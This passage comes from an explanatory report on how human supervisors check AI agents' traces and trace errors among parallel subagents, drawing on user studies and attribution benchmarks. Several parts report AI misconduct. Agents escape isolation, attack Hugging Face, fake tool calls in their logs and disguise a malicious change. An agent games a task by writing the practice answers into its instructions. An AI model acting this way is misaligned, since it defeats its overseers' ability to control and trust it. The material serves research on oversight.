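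People also worked longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the extra checking. Several participants found the specification confusing because it separated the results from the steps that produced them, which may be why they opened the trace.

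On average, participants liked the specification best and the original Magentic-UI trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the original trace came first. The study didn't measure how accurate people were with the original trace alone, so we don't know whether those eight were right.

### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 said something like this. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Four people, including three of those six, cited the supporting evidence on the screen.

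People reading a flowchart can easily make this mistake because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For the Yellowstone question, the agent had to find hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant caught an error because the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. A box labelled "check that reviewers have children" would have looked the same whether the agent had read the reviews properly or misread half of them.

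A sensible-looking process is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. Suppose an agent gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the process looks sensible for 45 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Of the 85 answers with a sensible-looking process, 45 are right, so seeing such a process raises the chance that an answer is right from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

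*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer. High school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, judged a model's answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 54.2 percent of the wrong ones, and those who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 54.0 percent.

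Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh, because people who saw the reasoning also accepted more of the right answers (75.0 percent, against 60.4 percent for those who didn't), which raised their overall accuracy from 53.8 to 60.4 percent. It is more worrying that when participants found the reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7 percent of answers correct, although only a little over half were. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and were more accurate. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer.

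An explanation that argued both for and against the answer best prevented mistaken acceptance, at 46.9 percent of wrong answers. That is only about seven judgments in a hundred better than showing the answer alone. The figures are also only a loose guide to how people read traces, because a model's reasoning about a physics problem differs from a record of actions on a website.

Diagrams can sometimes help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people look for errors in solutions to school maths problems. Participants found 85.6 percent of errors with an interactive diagram of the steps and 73.5 percent with ordinary text, and they were slightly faster with the diagram. But they found 80.6 percent with interactive text, which highlighted key numbers and showed one step at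 a time, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the diagram.

These solutions had only four to seven steps, and everything needed to check a step was on the screen. A reader can see the mistake in a box containing "6 × 4 = 28", but can't check a box saying that the agent read some reviews without seeing the reviews. Also, 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, a far higher rate than in most agents' work.

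### A checklist linked to the trace

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Requirements the agent had met had a green tick, those the evidence contradicted had a red cross, and those that remained unknown had a yellow question mark.

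Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They used the linked checklist for four answers and a close copy of the original display for the other four. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

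| Measure | Original display | Linked checklist | Hedges' g (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73 percent | 77 percent | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
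| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the checklist and 35 out of 48 with the original display. The interval for the difference runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show whether the checklist helps. The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments were about right answers, which people sometimes rejected with the original display.

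People who caught a wrong answer did so about 41 seconds sooner with the checklist, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. *An Interface for Observing and Steering Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that people found key elements of a trace 38 percent faster with its interface, AgentGUI. Finding a passage sooner doesn't necessarily help someone judge it better.

The largest effect was on the confidence of people who were wrong. Their average confidence differed by 1.18 points between the two displays, which is 0.88 times the typical spread of about 1.34 (0.85 after the correction). With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one. With the checklist, that gap disappeared (4.82 compared with 4.71). Feeling unsure might lead a supervisor to look again or ask a colleague, and people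 using the checklist seem to have lost that warning.

Participants made only 11 mistaken acceptances with each display, and the lower end of the interval is barely above zero. The calculation also appears to treat several judgments by one person as if they came from different people, so the interval may be too narrow. A larger study could find a much smaller effect.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got one. One participant complained that a tick looked like complete certainty. Another accepted an answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants also tended to check where mistakes would be obvious, such as in the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The shop's report would probably pass that kind of check,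 because the agent added up the remaining orders correctly.

### Checks that miss the error

Radar watchers overestimated how easily they would notice changes, and people who work with coding agents can be just as overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants failed to resolve 43 of these 71 defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

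In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the work than run the supplied tests. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

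In one defect much like the shop's, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

The manager could do something similar without reading any of the trace. If a customer spent $100 and returned an item worth $10, the finance department counts $90 for that order, while the agent's report counts $0. She could find the error by checking a single order like that, if she thought to look for one.

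Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that spending longer helps people find defects, because fixing a defect also takes time. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, thoroughness ratings averaged 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught it.

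### Differences from everyday use

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made all the summaries, checklists and highlights in the second and third studies by hand. In the second study, they also replaced screenshots that the agent had taken before a page finished loading with better ones. A product would have to do this work automatically, and its mistakes could make people less accurate than they were with the hand-made versions.

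Parts of this work are already automatic in other settings. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a way to train agents to use computers in which language models write criteria for each task and score the run against them step by step. The developers keep runs that score at least 0.8 as training examples. Scoring errors matter less when choosing training data than when advising a supervisor. Developers can discard a good run that gets a low score, but a supervisor who sees a false tick may approve bad work.

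The questions in the second and third studies also had one accepted answer, except where "insufficient information" counted as correct. Real requests are often looser. In the first study, one participant received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the results. A checklist written before the run would not include those changes unless someone updated it.

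The agent used GPT-4o (2024) in the second study and GPT-5 (2025) in the third, and newer models may make different mistakes. The researchers also deliberately made half the answers in the third study wrong, so a supervisor whose agent is usually right might check less carefully than these participants did.

Participants in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many answered the question themselves instead of relying on the trace, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. They could do this because most questions took only a few minutes to research, whereas the manager can't repeat forty minutes of programming every time she reviews a run. As in the code-review experiments, the participants also hadn't set the tasks themselves.

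### Showing what the agent did not find

A list of actions doesn't show what an agent never did. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly. A participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the flowchart and citations made the results seem more certain than they were.

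Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that traces include information the agent looked for but didn't find, sources it didn't investigate, dead ends, and other ways it could have done the task. For the aquarium, the answer could have included a line such as "Youth ticket price not found; I used an estimate". People would then have known about the guess without searching the trace.

The shop's error would be harder to expose this way. The agent never looked for the finance department's rule, so a list of failed searches wouldn't mention it. A list of assumptions might, unless the software that wrote it relied on the agent's comment, which treats all refunds alike.

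The researchers also suggest letting people correct an assumption and have the agent continue from that point instead of repeating the whole run. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes an agent called Pista that divides its work into steps people can inspect and change as it goes. The manager would need to go back to a step that finished while she was away and restore the totals in the database as well as the code.

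Another proposal, called a cognitive forcing function, is to ask people to think about the problem before they see the machine's answer. For example, before showing the manager any green ticks, the software could ask her to write down how much a $100 order with a $10 refund should add to sales. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test this, and people in a hurry might find it annoying.

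## Working out which parallel subagent did what

A manager who finds an error can reject the work without knowing which agent caused it, but she needs to know that to prevent the error next time or work out what else might be wrong. If one subagent misread how the shop stores refunds, everything else it reported needs rechecking, while the other subagents' work may be fine.

"Which agent did this?" can mean which agent performed the action, which one decided on it, or which one made an earlier mistake that led to it. For example, one agent may edit a line of code because a second agent told it to, and the second may have relied on a third agent's mistake.

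### Three subagents and one failing test

Suppose the manager asks the agent to count partially refunded orders at their reduced value. The orchestrator starts three subagents in the same folder. A researcher finds out how the database stores refunds, a coder changes the sales calculation, and a tester writes a test based on a real order. The database stores order amounts in dollars but refunds in cents, and the researcher doesn't notice the difference.

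| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Researcher | Reports that refunds are in dollars |
| 10:03 | Orchestrator | Tells the coder to subtract each refund from the order amount |
| 10:06 | Coder | Edits the sales calculation |
| 10:08 | Tester | Saves everything in the folder as one commit |
| 10:09 | Tester | Runs the new test, which fails |

The test checks that a $100 order with a $10 refund totals 90. The database stores the refund as 1,000 cents, so the new code calculates 100 − 1,000 = −900.

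The coder probably wrote the wrong line in the diff, because it is in the sales calculation, which was the coder's job. The diff doesn't show who made the change, so the manager would be inferring this from how the orchestrator divided up the work.

Git, the version-control software that most projects use, can show which commit last changed each line. Here that commit is under the tester's name, because the tester committed the coder's edit along with its own test.

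The message log points to the researcher, who was the first to get the units wrong.

All three records are accurate. The coder made the edit, the orchestrator decided on it, and the researcher made the earlier mistake. The tester only committed the line, and its test exposed the problem, so a manager who relied on the commit history would wrongly blame the tester.

Now suppose the researcher had written, "Refunds look like dollars, but I only checked orders from before 2023", and was right about those orders. The mistake would then be the orchestrator's, because it turned a limited finding into a general rule. The manager could discover this only from the original message. An orchestrator's final summary merges its subagents' reports and could easily leave out the researcher's caveat, just as single agents' summaries leave out most of what they did.

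### Records that keep agents apart

Every action needs a record of which agent took it, and the software that starts the agents should give each one an identity. A commit's author name normally comes from a setting on the computer, so if all the subagents use the manager's settings, they all commit under her name. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message naming the product, which distinguishes an agent's commits from a person's but not one subagent's from another's.

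Each call also needs a link to the call that started it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software, gives every operation an ID and records the ID of its parent. With those links, the manager could trace the coder's edit back to the orchestrator's instruction. But the researcher didn't start the coder, so the researcher's mistake wouldn't appear among the edit's parents. To find it, she would need the messages between agents, including the sender, recipient and full text of each.

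Separate working copies would have prevented the confusion in the commit history. Git can give each subagent its own folder and branch, a separate series of commits that someone merges later. The tester could then have saved only its own files. But it would have been testing the old calculation until someone merged the branches, and whoever merges them can introduce new errors. Separate folders also don't help with a shared database. If two subagents recalculate the same monthly totals, the database keeps whatever the last one wrote.

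This separation can disappear at the end of a run, because many projects squash a branch when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one. The main history then no longer shows which subagent wrote which line, although the original commits remain as long as someone keeps the branch. Keeping the branches until she finishes her review would take the manager almost no effort.

### A graph of prompts, actions and results

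Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe a way to store these links in a single graph. It extends PROV, a general standard for provenance with three basic classes: entities (data), activities (things that happen) and agents (the people or software responsible). PROV-AGENT adds a class for AI agents, along with classes for tool calls, calls to a language model, prompts and responses. Part of the graph for the shop might look like this:

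```
The edit               associated with   the coder
The edit               informed by       a model call
The model call         used              a prompt: "refunds are in dollars"
The model's response   attributed to     the coder
```

If the graph also covered the orchestrator and the researcher, the manager could trace the false statement from the coder's prompt back to the researcher's response. She could also find everything that depended on that response. Souza and colleagues designed the graph for questions such as where an error began, which agents' decisions it passed through and which later results it affected.

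Flowcept is an open-source tool for recording provenance. A developer marks each tool an agent can use, and Flowcept then records that tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with details such as the model's name.

The demonstration involved a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses how to print each layer, and each choice affects the next, so one mistake could carry through thousands of layers. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still in development. The demonstration shows how someone could trace an error, but it didn't measure how often people succeed.

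The first version stores only an agent's ID and name. It creates them when a tool server starts, so three subagents sharing one server might get the same identity. Recording a tool's inputs and outputs can also miss its effects. A tool that runs whatever command the agent types may return only "done", even if the command has changed forty files.

A graph of a long run can be as hard to read as the log it came from. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar links in a display that lets people move between an agent's results and the decisions behind them.

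### The earliest mistake that mattered

Provenance links narrow down where an error could have come from, but someone still has to decide which step was to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, suggest asking what would have happened if one agent had acted correctly. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is a decisive error if

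Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest gets the blame.

In the shop's run, the test would have passed if the researcher's report had been correct, if the orchestrator had given a better instruction, or if the coder had checked the units and converted them. A different commit would have made no difference. The rule picks the researcher because its mistake came first. That is a sensible place to start, but choosing the earliest error is only a convention. The manager might do better to have the coder check units in future, since that would also catch other agents' mistakes.

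The definition assumes that only one agent acts at a time. When subagents work simultaneously, two mistakes may have no clear order, and correcting one agent's action could change what another finds when it opens a shared file. Codex's subagents often take turns, so the definition would suit many Codex runs better than truly parallel ones.

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but one, Magentic-One, was a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84.3 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they discussed these until everyone agreed.

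The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps in three different ways. These are averages across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1 percent | 14.2 percent |
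| Repeatedly choose the half of the log containing the mistake | 40.5 percent | 13.6 percent |
| Guess at random | 20.6 percent | 11.6 percent |

The best score for identifying the agent, 53.5 percent, and the best score for identifying the step, 14.2 percent, come from different methods, and 14.2 percent is only slightly better than guessing. Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but the model has trouble finding a particular step. In the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

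An approximate answer may still be useful. When the researchers counted any answer within five steps of the right one, reading the whole log succeeded for 43.1 percent of Magentic-One's failures. A manager could read the ten or so steps around the answer herself, but more than half the time the right step would not be among them.

The methods also did better across many runs than on any single one. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. That would help a manager decide which subagent to improve or replace, even if she couldn't trust the result for last night's run.

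As with LongRCA Bench, part of the difficulty is that careful readers can disagree about which step was to blame, so a model may sometimes lose marks for a defensible answer.

### Training a model to assign blame

In *AgenTracer*, a different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find decisive errors. They needed far more labelled failures than people could label by hand, so they generated over 2,000 automatically, in two ways.

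Failed runs were analyzed with counterfactual replay. A language model that could see the correct answer proposed a correction to the first step, and the software reran the task from there. If the run still failed, the model tried correcting the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction made the run succeed was blamed for the failure.

For successful runs, they used fault injection, in which software corrupted one step and reran the rest. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was the decisive error.

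Replay can lead you to blame an agent that made no mistake. In the shop's run, the orchestrator reasonably asked the researcher how the database stored refunds. But a corrected request that told the researcher to check the units against a recent order might also have made the run succeed. Replay would then point to the orchestrator because its step came first. The researchers told the correcting model to make small changes that didn't reveal the solution, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A rerun can also succeed by luck, since a language model may act differently each time.

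The AgenTracer paper compares AgenTracer-8B with several larger models on Who&When. A supervisor usually doesn't have the correct answer to compare with, so the most relevant results are those where the models didn't have it either.

| Model | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Other systems: agent | Other systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8 percent | 20.7 percent | 63.7 percent | 37.3 percent |
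| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 percent | 19.0 percent | 51.1 percent | 38.8 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4 percent | 6.9 percent | 65.1 percent | 29.5 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9 percent | 3.4 percent | 59.5 percent | 21.9 percent |

AgenTracer-8B did best on Magentic-One's failures, but it found the right step in only one more run than Claude Sonnet 4 (12 against 11 out of 58). On the other systems, one of the larger models was slightly ahead on each measure. It is still impressive that such a small model kept up. All the models date from 2025, so the figures don't show how well the newest ones would do.

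An example in the *AgenTracer* paper resembles the shop's failing test. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, but gave the wrong answer. Qwen3-8B, the general model that the researchers trained further to make AgenTracer-8B, attributed the failure to an error by the coding agent at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 also identified step 6 but suggested there might be a deeper cause. AgenTracer-8B traced the failure to step 2, where the web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. The evidence for this didn't appear until step 11.

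The researchers also gave AgenTracer-8B's explanations back to the systems that had failed and let them try again. Performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, so diagnoses can help agents even when many of them are wrong. They may not help a person, though, because someone given a confident but mistaken diagnosis may stop looking for the real cause.

*ParallelPilot*'s question about recalling what an agent had accomplished measures how hard people find this kind of work, but not how accurately they do it. To measure accuracy, a researcher could ask people which subagent edited a particular file, or whose message that subagent had relied on, and check their answers against the log.

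### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) shows how much work it can take to establish which agent did what when the records weren't designed for that. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a shared storage system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done.

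The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, one for each agent run, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators couldn't read all this themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

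To find out which agent wrote a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that posted it. At first they had only about 285 transcripts and could find the author of just three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face in their sample. (OpenAI later found six.) OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. From a new random sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. The investigators had also refined their method by then, but most of the improvement probably came from the missing transcripts.

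#### Names and signatures

The agents had chosen their own names, and nothing stopped an agent from using another's name. The investigators were unsure at first whether a name always referred to the same agent. After tracing messages to transcripts, they concluded that it usually did, with occasional cases of mistaken identity. One agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action as a result.

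Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key next to its name, then attached signatures that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. By the end of July 13th, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than one percent of the messages on the board. A signature proved that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not who that was. At least one agent also seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The shop could avoid most of this trouble by having its software assign each subagent's identity rather than relying on subagents to identify themselves.

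#### Instructions and influence

The agent that wrote a message isn't necessarily the one that decided on the work. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had at some point received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

To find out whether one agent had influenced another, the investigators also had to know which agents had read what. On July 9th, an agent created a "mailbox" where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. About eight hours after that, a third agent made a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth had looked at it and copied the idea. A list of who posted what would make this look like one idea spreading through four agents,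 when the second had probably thought of it independently.

#### Missing times and altered records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, such as in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and trying to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Even a 12-second error could make it look as if an agent had acted on a message that didn't exist yet, because agents posted a message about every seven seconds on average, not counting files.

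When an agent's isolated environment reset, the reset erased the agent's recent history from both its transcript and its memory, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent later came across its own messages and didn't remember sending them. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, also contained faked tool calls. The transcript showed one command, but the agent had arranged for a different one to run. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but say they may have missed subtler cases. The action log is therefore better than a summary only if the agent cannot tamper with the software that writes the log.

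#### Errors in the investigation

The AI agents that helped with the investigation made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, far too many for three people to check in the time they had.

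A manager who asks the orchestrator which subagent broke a test faces a smaller version of this problem, because the orchestrator may repeat the researcher's account or leave out its own part in what happened. She should ask for the log entries behind its answer. With only three subagents, she has time to read them.

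## Views built around decisions, outputs and workflow

A log lists events in the order they happened, but the manager's questions rarely follow that order. She may want to know what the agent decided about refunds, where a total came from, or what the run changed outside the code. Three systems from 2026 keep the full record of a run but rearrange it to help answer such questions, much as CHEX let radar watchers sort changes by aircraft. Atlas organises a run by the agent's decisions and outputs, AgentGUI by kind of activity, and Trace2Flow by how data passed between steps.

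### Choices that people found by accident

Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents almost every day. The agents' runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours, and nine of the 12 interviewees typically needed at least an hour afterwards to make sense of the results.

All 12 interviewees had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another traced an invalid experiment to a single incorrect if-statement, but only looked for it because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found a mistake in how it had done so. Someone caught each of these errors, so the interviews can't show how many similar ones went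 unnoticed.

Several interviewees had made their own displays. One built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, stages of a task as columns and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells. The same person kept the research goals in a file and told the agent to consult it at every review. All the interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were useful.

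### Goals, decisions and artifacts

Suh and colleagues divide a run into three levels:

- the goal level, or what the run was for;
- the decision level, or what the agent chose, considered and set aside;
- the artifact level, or what the agent collected and produced, such as papers, hypotheses, experiments and reports.

These aren't the same as Endsley's three levels, which describe how well someone understands a situation.

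Atlas displays the decisions as a tree, with the goal at the root and a node for each turn the agent took. Some branches are paths the agent pursued. Others are paths it deferred, which remain open for later, or ruled out, with a reason. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was supposed to serve the goal, and which artifacts it used or produced. Part of a tree for the shop might look like this:

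```
Goal: stop the sales report counting refunds twice
   Decide what to do with part-refunded orders
      Pursued     Leave them out of the total
      Deferred    Ask the manager which rule applies
      Ruled out   Count them at their reduced value
                  Reason: the instruction doesn't mention them
```

The line about reduced value would probably remind the manager of the finance department's rule. The diff doesn't show options the agent rejected. Seeing a rejected option can therefore jog the reader's memory as well as give them new information, provided the agent considered the right option and recorded it.

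Atlas can arrange artifacts in six ways: as a list, a timeline, topic clusters, a table, a two-axis chart, or a graph of how artifacts relate. The graph can show, for example, which papers led to a hypothesis and which experiment tested it. When users switch arrangements, the item they selected stays selected. They can also follow a link from an artifact to the decision that produced it.

In an example from the paper, a researcher notices in the cluster view that one topic has few papers. He learns from the tree that this is because the agent had ruled that topic out. He then opens the experiment behind a confident finding and sees that the agent counted answers as correct only if they matched the expected wording exactly. He considers this too strict for open-ended questions, so he no longer trusts the size of the effect.

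### Ratings from 14 researchers

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each supplied two questions from their own work. An agent investigated each question unattended. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat window and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The runs averaged 84 minutes and 170 artifacts, most of them papers the agent had found.

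| Median rating | Standard workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the artifacts (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is easier) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. The log in the standard workspace contained the same deferred and ruled-out paths, but people struggled to find them among the agent's running commentary. With Atlas, eight participants treated the abandoned paths as a list of things to try next. After noticing that the agent had tested only two of its hypotheses, one participant decided to test two more.

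The study did not measure accuracy. The decision-transparency score is based on how strongly people agreed with three statements, including "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue." Atlas has a display built to show those directions, so a high rating is unsurprising. The researchers could have asked participants to name the paths the agent had ruled out, about six per run on average, and checked their answers against the log, which would have been close to SAGAT. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that Atlas makes people better at verifying an agent's work.

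Participants also felt more confident about their next steps with Atlas. But confidence can rise without accuracy, as it did with the linked checklist for traces, and the Atlas study didn't check whether the results participants were willing to build on were sound. Some participants thought the two interfaces were about equally useful for judging whether findings answered the research question.

The two sets of runs also differed, averaging 190 artifacts in the standard workspace and 151 in Atlas. Individual runs varied so much in size that this gap could easily be chance, but the extra artifacts may have made the standard workspace feel more tiring.

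Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One of them had thought, based on the chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, until Atlas's tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Returning supervisors most need to catch this kind of error, though this is only one case.

### Looking up facts in AgentGUI

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly and accurately people found facts about a run. AgentGUI shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk brings up several views of the same run: a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls, a chart of how it spent its time, its commands, and the files it produced.

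Eight participants each used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, and Hermes Dashboard, the agent's ordinary viewer, to answer a similar number about another. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. In some, the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in others it improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Both displays contained the same five categories of information, and the quiz included hints about where to look.

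| | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80 percent | 93 percent |

AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about the agent's output files (74 seconds) and how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). AgentGUI charts the time spent, while dashboard users had to work it out from message timestamps.

The statistical test assumes the display made no difference, so each of the eight people's score gaps was equally likely to favour either display. That gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. For accuracy, 8 of these produce an average gap at least as large as the real one, so p = 8/256, or 0.031. But one person's score of 50 percent with the dashboard accounts for some of that gap. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84 percent.

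Looking up facts is only part of a review, as one run in the study shows. The agent's instructions for the medical model scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the final test. The agent had written the practice answers into the instructions, which broke the rules of the task. A person could correctly find every file and duration in that run without realising the agent had cheated. Zhao and colleagues also gave participants the questions, whereas the manager has to think of her own.

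### A workflow made after the task

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can detect errors. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph like those in n8n, a popular tool for automating office tasks. Each box is an operation, such as reading a spreadsheet or classifying a review, and each arrow shows data passing from one operation to another. Users can click a box to see its inputs, outputs and settings, and can rerun that step alone.

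Twenty people who used agents at least weekly took part in two or three sessions each, for a total of 46 sessions. In each session they read a workplace scenario and the agent's prompt, watched a recorded run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In half the sessions they also had the workflow. Every run contained a mistake, either in the prompt or in what the agent did.

| Task | Mistake | Correct without workflow | Correct with workflow |
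|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | Agent took a fictional place to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | Prompt swapped the articles for Slack with those for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | Prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | Agent added the old reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 (30 percent) | 15 of 23 (65 percent) |

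The workflow graph helped most when the mistake changed its shape. In the book task, the graph had branches for two sheets instead of three, and one participant pointed to the missing branch as evidence. In the job applicant task, the graph would look the same whether or not the place on the CV existed, so people had to question the CV's text. In the review task, the mistake was visible only as a missing arrow between the step that read the old reviews and the step that added the new ones, and most people overlooked it.

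A workflow of the shop's run would have a box for the command that recalculated twelve months of totals, so the manager would learn about the database change even though the diff omits it. The decision to drop part-refunded orders would be harder to see. To find it, she would have to open a box labelled something like "edit sales_report.py" and understand the new condition.

The overall difference was statistically significant after adjusting for task, session and participant, but its size is very uncertain. The estimated odds of a correct judgment were about 14 times higher with the workflow (e^2.62), with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to over 100.

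Every run was flawed, so the right answer was always that the agent had not completed the task, and a display that only made people more suspicious would also have raised the score. Including some correct runs would have shown whether people who saw the workflow also reject good work more often.

Without the workflow, participants had the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the results. The workflow added the inputs and outputs of individual steps, so some of its benefit may come from those details rather than the graph.

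### How people checked the work

Wu and colleagues used screen recordings to see how participants reached their judgments. Without the workflow, people checked only the final output in 10 of 23 sessions, and only one of those judgments was right. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, one of them marked as a fit, and assumed the agent had succeeded. Others didn't read long lists of results.

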